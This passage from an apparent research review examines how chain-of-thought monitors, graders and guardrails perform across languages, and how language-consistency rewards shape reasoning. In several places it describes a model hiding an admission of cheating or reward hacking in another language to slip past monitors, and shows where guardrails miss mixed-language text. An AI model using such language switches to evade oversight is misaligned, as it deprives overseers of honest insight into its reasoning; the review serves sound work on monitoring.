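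These numbers make the judges look less consistent than they were. Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct answers, so a good judge should nearly always say "correct", and its verdicts would then nearly always match by chance. On one question-answering set, GPT-3.5 said "correct" 97.7% of the time. The expected rate of chance matches, P_e, was therefore about 0.954, so GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.14 corresponds to matching verdicts in 96% of cases. On the same questions, GPT-4o had a higher kappa, 0.37, but its verdicts matched less often, in about 91% of cases.

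Fu and Liu later worked with Yi Fan on a fairer test. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) used multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, pairing each question once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. It compared two general language models with Jev, a cheaper model that outputs a probability for each verdict and writes no text.

| Judge | Same verdict as in English | Kappa over 23 languages | Cost per 1,000 answers |
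|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 97.8% | 0.95 | $0.82 |
| Jev | 93.4% | 0.81 | $0.026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 0.63 | $0.16 |

Judges have clearly improved, but by less than the rise in kappa from 0.3 to 0.95 suggests. When verdicts are split about evenly, a kappa of 0.95 means matching verdicts in roughly 97.5% of cases, compared with 91% for GPT-4o on a different task. Weaker judges still have problems in particular languages. Jev's verdicts matched its English ones for 96.8% of answers in Albanian but only 77.5% in Yoruba.

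The direction of a grader's errors matters as much as their number. In low-resource languages, Jev accepted many wrong answers that it had rejected in English. These made up 8.25% of all answers and about one in six wrong answers, compared with about one in fifty wrong answers for GPT-6.1. If Jev supplied the reward in training, a model could earn credit for those wrong answers by switching to a low-resource language. Qwen mostly made the opposite error and rejected correct answers, which would discourage a model from using those languages. Training would therefore probably push a model towards other languages with some graders and towards English with others.

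Jev is less consistent than GPT-6.1, and this is more of a practical problem because developers have a good reason to use Jev anyway. A training run can require millions of verdicts, and GPT-6.1 costs about 32 times as much on this task.

Better instructions may not help much. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected 1.07 million scores from four older open models in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource. The choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the style of instructions. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Gemma had given unusually low scores with the plain English instructions, so part of its increase may have little to do with language. Even so, a developer can't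 assume instructions that work for one judge will work for another. Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between English and translated instructions for Jev.

### Scores that rise when the language changes

Many graders and monitors give a score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompted judges and four reward models (models trained to score answers for reinforcement learning) on the same content in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The prompted judges' average scores differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and languages with less text on the web tended to score higher. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic were near the top, and English, French and Italian were near the bottom.

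The usual test of a reward model checks whether it scores a good answer above a bad answer to the same question. This test can't detect scores that are too high in one language. If both answers are in Ukrainian and both scores are inflated by the same amount, the better answer still scores higher. But a fixed threshold accepts more answers when scores are inflated. One reward model ranked pairs correctly 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but under a shared threshold it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

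Much of the bias is a uniform shift in each language's scores. Adjusting them by a fixed amount per language reduced the differences in acceptance rates by 61% on average. The rest of the bias depends on the individual item or on how widely each language's scores vary. The adjustment requires knowing the language of the text. In a test with mixed-language text, the language detector often chose the wrong language, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

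Zhou and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores might learn to change language for extra reward. They did not train one, but the GRPO formula shows how it could happen. If all the answers to a question are in the same language, a uniform shift cancels out, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. Suppose instead that a model writes six English answers and two Hindi answers of equal quality, and the reward model scores Hindi 0.5 points too high. The average is then 0.125 above the English score and the standard deviation is 0.217, so

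$$A_{\text{Hindi}} = \frac{0.5 - 0.125}{0.217} \approx +1.73 \qquad A_{\text{English}} = \frac{0 - 0.125}{0.217} \approx -0.58$$

A shift of 0.05 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In practice, answers also differ in quality, which would weaken the effect, especially if the shift is small. Even a small language bias could still matter when a model already mixes languages and its answers are otherwise about equally good.

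It's unclear why text in less common languages scores higher. Across languages, scores rose with the reward models' uncertainty about the text (a correlation of 0.81), which suggests that uncertainty raises scores. But when Zhou and colleagues compared chat answers within a single language, the more surprising ones mostly scored lower, so uncertainty can't be the whole explanation.

The results may also not hold for the latest judges or the least common languages. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern, with acceptance rates differing by 14 to 33 points between languages, but neither is a leading model any more. GPT-6.1 was encouragingly consistent, though Liu and colleagues tested it on right and wrong answers, which are easier to judge consistently than quality. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also found that stronger reward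 models scored translations more consistently. The "lower-resource" languages in Zhou and colleagues' test are mostly ones like Hindi and Ukrainian, which have far more text available than Yoruba does.

### Does reasoning mean the same thing in every language?

Even a monitor that understood every language perfectly would have trouble if models reasoned differently in different languages. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) made open models reason in the language of the question, then swapped the reasoning between languages. They tested versions of Qwen3 and models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, with up to 70 billion parameters.

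On 250 grade-school maths problems, a 14-billion-parameter model got 87% right in Chinese and 38% in Telugu. When given the Telugu reasoning instead of its own Chinese reasoning, it got only 40% of the Chinese questions right. When given the Chinese reasoning, it got 87% of the Telugu questions right. The quality of the reasoning therefore mattered much more than the language of the question.

Zhao and colleagues also translated the reasoning into English before swapping it. They suggest that models use reasoning better when it is in English, but the effect was small and inconsistent for this model. Accuracy rose by about two points on average for reasoning originally in Swahili and fell by about three for Telugu. Most of the problem seems to be in what the model wrote, which translation can't fix. This also complicates tests that use translated English traces to measure a monitor's invariance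 gap. A weak model's own Telugu reasoning probably contains more mistakes than a translation of its English reasoning, so a monitor that handles the translation well may do worse on what the model wrote in Telugu.

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed to match. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs repeated the planted error 12% of the time in English, 43% in German, and about 60% in Chinese, Thai and Swahili. A 70-billion-parameter one did so 24% of the time in English and 56% in Thai, but only 7% in Chinese.

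The results may mean that these models depend more on their written reasoning in languages other than English. That would be good for monitoring, because a model that needs the text can't easily leave out the important steps. But a model may also copy a wrong number because it is worse at noticing mistakes in that language. The Qwen3 models rarely repeated the error in any language, and Zhao and colleagues suspect these models had seen the problems before. None of the reasoning in this test involved misbehaviour, so the results don't show whether a model would write about cheating as openly in Thai as in English.

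### What carries over to monitors that read reasoning

Few studies directly test how well monitors read reasoning in other languages, so most of the case rests on this related evidence. The rates of harmful replies are the least useful part of it, because they depend on whether a model refuses, while a monitor only has to recognise what it is reading. A chat model can fully understand a request in Swahili and comply because it never learned to refuse in that language. Off-target replies are more informative, since a model that misunderstands a short request in Amharic would probably also be a poor monitor of Amharic reasoning.

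The person sending a harmful request can also choose the language the safeguards handle worst. A model that switches languages to reason better usually moves towards English or Chinese, which most monitors handle well. It would also be less accurate if it did long, difficult work in a low-resource language. In Zhao and colleagues' maths test, the 14-billion-parameter model got 86% of problems right in English and 26% in Swahili. This drop in accuracy is less of an obstacle when the model switches only for a single short admission, like the Chinese sentence in the median example, and it should shrink as models get better at more languages.

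The evidence on judges is more relevant to monitors, because both read another model's text and apply an instruction to it. It suggests that a leading model would read most languages nearly as well as English, while a cheap monitor might not. But the judges in these tests mostly assessed short answers, and in the test with GPT-6.1 exactly half of the answers were wrong. A monitor may have to find one revealing sentence in thousands of words, in a set of traces that are almost all harmless.

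Reward models tend to give higher quality scores to text in unfamiliar languages, but a monitor's errors could go in either direction. If unfamiliar text increases any score, a monitor that rates how suspicious the reasoning looks would raise more false alarms in those languages, as in the invented Thai example. If unfamiliar text instead makes models more lenient, the monitor would miss more misbehaviour.

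Reasoning that mixes languages might be easier to read than reasoning entirely in a low-resource language. Akinode and colleagues found that models gave fewer off-target replies when requests combined an African language with English, presumably because the English helped them follow the rest. Harmful replies also became slightly less common on average, although in older work cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, mixed-language requests got past GPT-4 about 40% of the time. A monitor that understands English should likewise get some help from the English around a foreign sentence, unless that English contains no hint that anything is wrong, as in the median example.

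## Keeping the model to one language

If monitors work poorly in some languages, a developer can try to stop the model from using them. The usual method is a language consistency reward, given when the model reasons in a chosen language. People who know that language can then follow the reasoning, and the developer only has to test and tune a monitor in one language instead of dozens. The developer also doesn't need to choose a threshold for text that mixes two languages.

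DeepSeek says it uses such a reward for readability. Mistral, a French AI company, gives a similar reason in *Magistral* (2025), the paper on its first reasoning models. In early runs without a language constraint, the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. The text was coherent, but Mistral considered it undesirable for users.

Users and monitors may need different languages, though. A Swahili speaker can check reasoning most easily in Swahili, which a cheap monitor may read badly. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) compared a reward for reasoning in English with a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Both worked in the languages used for training. Models rewarded for English used it in 90.7% of their answers, and models rewarded for the prompt's language used it in 94.9%.

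Models rewarded for reasoning in English did so more reliably in response to prompts in untrained languages than models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language matched those prompts. After training on a single language, the first group still reasoned in English 89.7% of the time. The second group matched the prompt's language only 35% of the time and used their training language 51% of the time. Training on several languages fixed this failure to match the prompt.

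For monitoring alone, English is therefore the obvious choice. The model can still answer in the user's language, since a developer can reward the language of the reasoning and the language of the answer separately. This would require measuring the two separately, as *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* does. But Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, point out that English reasoning is harder for billions of people to audit.

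### How DeepSeek and Mistral compute the reward

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

If a model writes 500 words of reasoning about an English problem and 100 of them are Chinese, it gets a language score of 0.8. DeepSeek adds this score directly to the rest of the reward. Before this stage, DeepSeek had also trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, so the language score could help preserve a habit the model already had.

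DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the language reward. The model's language consistency gradually got worse without the reward and stayed stable with it. The version trained with the reward had comparable mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. This is a direct comparison, but it covers only one small model. R1 itself switched languages fairly often on Li and colleagues' Chinese problems, despite the reward.

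Mistral gives a response 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 for a correct answer. It then strips formulas and code from the problem, the reasoning and the final answer, and runs the fastText language classifier on each. The response earns a further 0.1 if all three are in the same language, and nothing for a partial match. Mistral also translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and instructed the model to think and answer in the user's language. The resulting model followed the user's language with little switching, even in languages outside those six.

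Both rewards can keep most of the reasoning in one language, but they are poorly suited to catching a switch as brief as the single Chinese sentence in the median example. A model that admits to cheating in 20 Chinese words within 1,000 words of English reasoning loses 0.02 under DeepSeek's formula. GRPO can magnify a difference that small when all the answers in a group otherwise get the same reward, but not when some are right and others wrong. Mistral's classifier would probably still label the reasoning English, so the model would lose nothing. The detector in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* passed text with far more mixing than that.

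### How large a bonus has to be

In the earlier example of eight answers to one question, three of the four mixed-language answers were correct, but only one of the four single-language answers was. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.1 for using a single language. The average rewards are then

$$\text{mixed: } \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad \text{one language: } \frac{1}{4} + 0.1 = 0.35$$

The average over all eight answers is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Mixed answers therefore have an average advantage of +0.42 and single-language answers −0.42, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 without the bonus. Training still favours mixing, but slightly less strongly.

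If a correct answer earns v, and the two kinds of answer are correct with frequencies a_mixed and a_one, a bonus b makes a single language the better choice only when

$$b > v\,(a_{\text{mixed}} - a_{\text{one}})$$

If a model solves a problem 75% of the time when it mixes languages and 25% of the time when it uses only one, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the break-even bonus for using one language is 0.5. With a bonus of 0.6, single-language answers average 0.85 and mixed answers average 0.75, so training favours using one language. The model then becomes more consistent but solves the problem only 25% of the time, unless it also gets better at reasoning in one language as it practises.

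DeepSeek's reward can be worth up to 1, but mixed answers earn part of it too. If the mixed answers are 80% in the target language, they average 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55, while the single-language answers average 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so mixing still earns more. If only 40% of their words are in the target language, the mixed answers average 1.15 and earn less. The formula works well against reasoning that is mostly in another language but only weakly against the occasional borrowed phrase, which fits the switching that remained in R1.

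Measured accuracy gaps vary widely between languages. Barua and colleagues gave models questions in nine languages other than English and had them reason in English or in the language of the question. The table shows results on MATH500 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on 20,000 English reasoning traces. The last column applies the break-even formula, with a correct answer worth 1.

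| Language of the question | Correct, reasoning in English | Correct, reasoning in that language | Break-even bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 94.4% | 89.2% | 0.05 |
| Thai | 91.6% | 77.4% | 0.14 |
| Chinese | 96.0% | 70.6% | 0.25 |
| Marathi | 89.8% | 45.6% | 0.44 |
| Swahili | 71.4% | 21.2% | 0.50 |
| Telugu | 90.2% | 30.0% | 0.60 |

A bonus of 0.1 would be enough to keep this model reasoning in French but not in any of the other languages. A single fixed bonus is therefore likely to be too small for some languages.

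Larger models did not remove the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model in a series DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs understood questions in most languages well, but its accuracy on competition problems fell by 28.8% on average when it reasoned in those languages instead of English. It did no better in any of the nine languages than the 7-billion-parameter version did working entirely in English. Barua and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning is short, most of the gap between languages comes from understanding the question, and they found cases where reasoning in the question's own language worked better than reasoning in English.

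### Cross-lingual Collapse

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) shows the effect of such a gap in training. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, into five languages and trained three small models on them with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They counted the words in each script. In many runs, accuracy rose while the reasoning moved almost entirely into English, a shift they call Cross-lingual Collapse. The table shows the share of words still in the language of the question after training.

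| Language | OLMo 2 (1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 2.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 14.3% | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 1.4% | 84.1% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

OLMo 2, which was trained mostly on English text, switched to English in every language's run. Llama and Qwen stayed in Chinese and Japanese, and mostly in Korean, but each stopped using one of the two languages with less training text. Llama switched away from Ukrainian suddenly, between about steps 100 and 250, as its accuracy rose sharply.

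The researchers argue that the model samples some English solutions by chance, and that these succeed more often and so earn more reward. One odd result supports this. Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian and got only 39.7% of the Ukrainian problems right, although it scored 75.4% on the English versions. Reasoning in English would very probably have earned more reward, so the model probably kept to Ukrainian because it rarely sampled English solutions.

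Training on harder problems made Qwen more likely to switch away from Korean. After training on Korean GSM8K alone, it still wrote 94% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on the Korean version of MATH500 rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. The model also used much less Korean on general-knowledge questions, where its accuracy rose by only about two points.

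The improvement seems to come from applying English skills to questions in other languages. After a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model was trained on Chinese problems, the share of test problems it solved only when they were in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. That model wrote almost no Chinese after training, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote over 90% of its words in Chinese and got 91.3% of the problems right. So the language a model ends up writing in depends heavily on its earlier training, and a high score doesn't require switching to English.

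The researchers then tried several ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian. Both language rewards in the table had a weight of 0.5.

| Training | Correct on Ukrainian GSM8K | Ukrainian words |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Plus a reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Plus a bonus if at least half the words are Ukrainian | 62.1% | 85.0% |
| Discarding answers that are at least half English | 63.8% | 88.0% |
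| Less random sampling (temperature 0.8) | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Training on four languages at once | 63.5% | 79.6% |

Every method restored most of the Ukrainian but lowered the score by 5 to 9 points. The model had scored 53.8% before training, so with a language reward it kept about half of the 17-point improvement. The paper ranks the language reward above less random sampling, but the results in the table barely support this ranking, and the differences are small enough that another run could change the order of the methods. The drop was larger on harder problems, with less random sampling lowering the score by 5 points on GSM8K and 10 on MATH500.

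A weight of 0.5 was probably more than this model needed. Its accuracy in Ukrainian started about 17 points below what it would reach in English, and was about 8 points below after training with the language reward. The break-even bonus would therefore have fallen from roughly 0.17 to 0.08 during training. A developer might be able to start with a larger bonus and reduce it, but these estimates compare separate runs and may not hold within one.

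### Why Mistral reports so little cost

Mistral says its bonus kept the model to the user's language while maintaining performance, but its results leave the effect on performance unclear. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, Magistral Medium scored 73.6% in English, 69.3% in Spanish, 68.5% in French, 65.0% in Russian and 63.7% in Chinese. Mistral suggests the language constraint may explain this gap of 4 to 10 points, but adds that the model it started from had a similar gap.

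That is close to the loss in the Ukrainian experiment, so the two papers disagree less than their summaries suggest. However, the Ukrainian experiment compared different ways of training on the same questions, while Mistral compared translated questions with English ones. Translation can make a problem harder whatever language the model reasons in. Mistral's ablations cover batch size, training on mathematics or code alone, and other choices, but not the language reward, so the loss caused by that reward is unknown.

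There are also good reasons to expect a smaller drop in performance for Mistral. About 90% of its problems stayed in English, where keeping to the prompt's language has little effect on performance, and its main scores come from English tests. The other six languages all have plenty of training text, and Mistral started from much stronger models than a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

The size of the gap also helps explain why such a small bonus worked. A correct answer earns an extra 0.9, so even if reasoning in English closed the whole 9.9-point gap in Chinese, it would raise the average reward by only 0.9 × 0.099 ≈ 0.089, just under the bonus of 0.1. With a 50-point gap, like the Qwen3 model's in Swahili, it would raise the average reward by 0.45, and the bonus would fail.

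Wu and colleagues added a language reward of 1 to their multilingual training, which made the model more consistent in most languages but less accurate, especially in low-resource ones. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025) also found that controlling the reasoning language lowers accuracy. The size of the drop seems to depend mainly on how much worse the model reasons in the required language than in the one it would have chosen.

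### Other ways to control the language

Training on examples can narrow the accuracy gap. Barua and colleagues translated 1,000 English reasoning traces into each of nine languages and fine-tuned a separate model on each set. In low-resource languages, these models beat one trained on 20,000 English traces. In Telugu, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 15.3% on competition problems and from 15.5% to 34.0% on general questions. Results in French got slightly worse, probably because the model could already apply what it learned from English. Translated traces usually worked better than traces R1 wrote directly in the target language.

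Fine-tuning on examples alone may not match the accuracy of reinforcement learning, though. In the Cross-lingual Collapse experiments, Qwen kept 94.5% of its words in Korean on MATH500 after fine-tuning on translated solutions, including the harder ones. It scored 30.9%, below the 46.7% it reached by switching to English under reinforcement learning.

*LANG* (2026) rewards language consistency during reinforcement learning and also gives the model hints adapted to each language. On two multilingual maths tests, a combined score for language consistency and accuracy was 24.1% and 18.7% higher than with GRPO and a plain language reward. This suggests that part of the loss in accuracy comes from poor training in the target language and can be avoided.

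A developer can also control the language when the model writes its answer. Wu and colleagues started the reasoning with a short prefix in the target language. Language consistency reached 100% in ten languages, with Swahili the exception, and accuracy fell slightly. The model can still switch languages after the prefix. Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking certain words or scripts throughout the text, but it can also reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell on MATH500 when Li and colleagues blocked English words, and it fell far more when Wang and colleagues limited models to Hindi script.

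Steering changes the model's internal activations instead. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, ran small models on the same sentences in two languages and found the direction v in which the activations varied most. Since the sentences mean the same thing, this direction mainly reflects language. In the last two layers, they then changed each activation h to

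$$\tilde{h} = h + s\,\big((h-\bar{h})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where h̄ is the average activation and s sets the strength. If an activation lies 2 units from the average on the Chinese side, s = −1 moves it to the midpoint, and s = −3 moves it 4 units to the English side. Most of the best settings were between −2.2 and −5. The same formula would push an activation that is already on the English side towards Chinese, which may be one reason the method is so sensitive to its settings.

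Goncharov and colleagues tested it on talks that began in English and switched language halfway through. An index of language mixing in the continuations fell from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese and from 0.62 to 0.11 for Spanish, compared with 0.02 when the whole input was in English. The method takes little compute and needs no retraining. But they tested it only on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with English as the only target language, and didn't measure whether the models could still solve tasks. Small changes in the method's strength could also make the text repeat endlessly. The method is promising for monitoring, but these tests don't yet justify relying on it for reasoning models.

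### Can enforced readability hide the real reasoning?

Critics of this remedy say that it makes models less capable. The drift theorem does not show how large the loss would be, but the experiments suggest a large loss for reasoning in Telugu and, as in Wang and colleagues' logic puzzles, a small one for English. A developer who only wants the reasoning to be easy to monitor can choose English and avoid most of the loss.

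A more serious worry is that the model might write tidy reasoning that has little to do with how it reached the answer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when a grader rewards plausible-looking reasoning, models learn to produce it whether or not it matches their computation. Even graders that check each step can reward steps that look sound but play no part in the final answer.

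The best reply is that a language reward depends on which language the model writes in, not on how plausible the text is. "I'll hardcode the three answers" earns as much as an innocent English sentence, so the reward doesn't directly train the model to hide the cheat. And if a problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps, the model can't fill the whole text with something irrelevant and still get the answer right.

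That reply is weaker when the model reasons badly in the required language or can solve the problem without writing much, because it could then earn the bonus with fluent filler. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project to train a Greek reasoning model. Before training, the researchers test their reward against 28 ways of gaming it, including fluent Greek with no calculation and English placed inside code blocks. These tests exposed three flaws in a draft of the reward. The researchers also do not count a result as a success, however accurate the model is, if the reasoning's fidelity to Greek falls below 97%.

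A language reward also does little to offset a penalty for admitting to cheating. In the earlier word-list example, a cheating answer earned 0 if it admitted the cheat in English and 1 if it did so in Chinese. With a bonus of 0.1 for English, the scores become 0.1 and 1, even if the language check catches the Chinese sentence and withholds the bonus. The bonus would have to exceed 1 to make the Chinese admission score lower. Even then, a model that cheated in English without mentioning it would avoid the penalty and collect the bonus. Combining the reward and the penalty could therefore teach the model to hide the cheat entirely, when a multilingual monitor could have read the Chinese admission. A language reward is safer when training doesn't also penalise what the reasoning reveals.

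## Making monitors and graders work in every language

The other remedy is to let the model reason in any language and build checks that work in whichever language it uses. This avoids the loss of accuracy that a language reward can cause in Telugu or Swahili, and it still works when a model switches languages despite such a reward, as R1 did. But the developer then has to make the checks reliable in languages that no one on the team may be able to read.

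### Translating before checking

The simplest design translates each trace into English before an English monitor reads it, so the developer sets one threshold instead of dozens. Text that mixes languages needs no special treatment, since all of it comes out in English. In the median example, the monitor would find a plain admission of hardcoding between two innocuous sentences.

The monitor then depends on the quality of the translation. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested judges that grade answers about images, using a benchmark translated by Gemini models of different strengths. One judge's average accuracy was 68.8% with the best translator, 64.4% with a weaker one and 58.1% with the weakest. A monitor might lose less accuracy, because the benchmark was translated out of English and models are generally better at translating into English, which is what a monitor needs.

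A translator can also fail on the harmful passages a monitor most needs to catch. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guardrail for 46 languages, describes using large models to translate harmful requests. Some models refused in the target language. One Swahili refusal got past a filter for English refusal phrases and entered the data with a "harmless" label. In Yoruba, repetitive loops affected more than 27% of one provider's output.

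If a translator refused to translate a plan to cheat, the monitor would receive only a polite refusal and would have nothing to flag. A refused or looping translation should therefore count as an alarm. Loops are easy to detect. HaloGuard's developers discard a translation if any pair of words occurs at least four times, or if distinct words make up less than 40% of the text. They also found that translators turn slang and terse notes into formal prose unless told otherwise, which could make a blunt admission sound more innocent than it was.

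### Training one guardrail for many languages

A guardrail that reads the original text avoids these problems, but labelled examples are scarce in most languages. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. They started from XLM-R, a model that represents text as numbers and was already trained on all 100. They translated one set of harmful requests into every language, averaged XLM-R's representations for each language, and used the averages to group the languages into eight clusters. Then they picked one or two data-rich languages from each cluster, translated 30,000 labelled examples into them, and trained the model to separate safe text from unsafe.

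Across six benchmarks, the larger version of the CREST guardrail had a reported average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in eleven low-resource languages absent from its training. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the catch rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Related languages seem to be good substitutes for each other in training. A version trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. On requests that mix languages, CREST scored 92.5, while DuoGuard, a guardrail of similar size, scored 53.1.

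These scores overstate CREST's performance. HarmBench, one of the six benchmarks, contains only harmful requests, so false alarms are impossible, and CREST's F1 of 86.9 there means it caught about 77% of the requests. The non-English tests were also mostly machine-translated, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected examples, the larger version's F1 was only 56.8.

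In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter guardrail to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. They fine-tuned it on explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, then used GRPO to reward correct verdicts, gradually adding examples with more slang and local references. The training languages were English, Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian. The table converts their F1 scores into approximate catch rates, which is possible because these tests, too, contain only harmful requests.

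| Guardrail | English | Mixed languages | Surrounded by harmless low-resource text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 97% | 94% | 86% |
| GuardReasoner | 91% | 87% | 65% |
| WildGuard | 91% | 69% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68% | 63% | 5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 77% | 30% | 1% |

GuardReasoner also outputs reasons for its verdicts, and it came second throughout despite being trained only on English. This suggests that writing out reasons makes a guardrail more robust to mixed-language text, although GuardReasoner had more training data than most of the others. All of these requests were harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

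MrGuard also switched mostly to English when Yang and colleagues removed from its training a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt. Its accuracy stayed about the same, but they kept the reward so that users could read the explanations. A developer who wants to audit a monitor's verdicts might prefer to leave the reward out, so that the explanations are mostly in English.

Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, fine-tuned a model built for Southeast Asian languages and tested it on about 266,000 prompts in English and nine of the region's languages, including Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. It caught 97.2% of unsafe prompts, compared with 49% for Llama Guard, and 98.9% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. Given the size of the test set, that works out to wrongly flagging about 0.6% of safe prompts.

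The task was probably easier than real monitoring. The safe prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions and the unsafe ones from other datasets, so the model could have learned to tell the sources apart. Unsafe prompts also made up more than a third of the test set. If they made up one in 1,000, about 14% of alarms would be correct at the same error rates.

Unbalanced training data can teach a classifier to treat a language itself as harmful. HaloGuard's developers at first translated only harmful examples, and the resulting classifier flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. They solved this by also translating a harmless counterpart of each example. Other guardrails flag too little. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several had high precision outside English only because they raised few alarms. The F1 of one version of Qwen3Guard fell from 84 on a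 set of parallel prompts to 52 on toxic prompts collected in many languages. The number of languages a guardrail supports is therefore a poor guide to its quality. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that guardrails advertised for 17 and 119 languages both rely substantially on machine-translated English data.

Using any of these models on a chain of thought would take further work. They mostly classify short user requests, and a plan to hardcode test answers looks nothing like a request for a weapon. XLM-R also reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so CREST would have to read a 10,000-token trace in about 20 pieces. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per piece would mean false alarms on about 11% of harmless traces.

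### Treating a switch as a warning

A check can react to a language switch without understanding the text that follows. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model rate the legibility of reasoning from 0 to 4. Reasoning entirely in a language other than the prompt's scores 0, a mix of languages scores 2, and clear reasoning in the prompt's language scores 4. The metric assumes that the first person to monitor the reasoning is the user who wrote the prompt. They also consider an unexpected switch an anomaly that a monitor should flag.

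A separate coverage score measures whether the reasoning includes every step needed to reach the answer. A complete German solution to an English geometry question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The median example would get about 2 for legibility, because one of its three sentences is in Chinese.

The team scored the legibility of five models' reasoning traces on hard problems the models had answered correctly. All five averaged at least 97% of the maximum. The rater noticed foreign languages only in DeepSeek-R1, which occasionally switched to Chinese but still averaged 99.2%. A trace that mixes languages loses half the available points, so at most 1.6% of R1's traces can have been scored as mixed. The few traces that matter could still be hard to read without lowering the average much.

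Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rule makes little sense for translation tasks, or for a model that does most of its reasoning in one language whatever the prompt. They suggest that a later version could accept any high-resource language. The metric describes how a model writes by default and can't replace tests in which a model tries to evade a monitor. They also advise developers not to train on the metric, since a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target.

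The metric is useful for comparing successive versions of a model, because a sudden rise in switching is worth investigating whatever the cause. It would work much less well for flagging individual traces. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77% of Chinese maths problems, almost certainly without hiding anything. A model that reasons in English about every Arabic question would score 0 on all of them. Accepting English as well as the prompt's language would fix that case, but a model that cheats without mentioning it in its reasoning would still get a full legibility score.

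### Reading the model's internal activity

A monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of the text itself. Activations may depend less on language than the words do. Models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, and Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, asked whether this is because the models have no usable representation of the harm or because they have one that fails to trigger a refusal.

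Using requests in ten high-resource languages, they averaged the activations at one layer for harmful requests (μ_H) and for harmless ones (μ_N). The difference gives a direction v, and a request with activations h(x) gets a harmfulness score s(x):

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert} \qquad s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

They then scored requests in other languages, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored above a harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the models rarely refused. So the information needed to tell them apart was usually there. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and many fell below the range associated with refusal.

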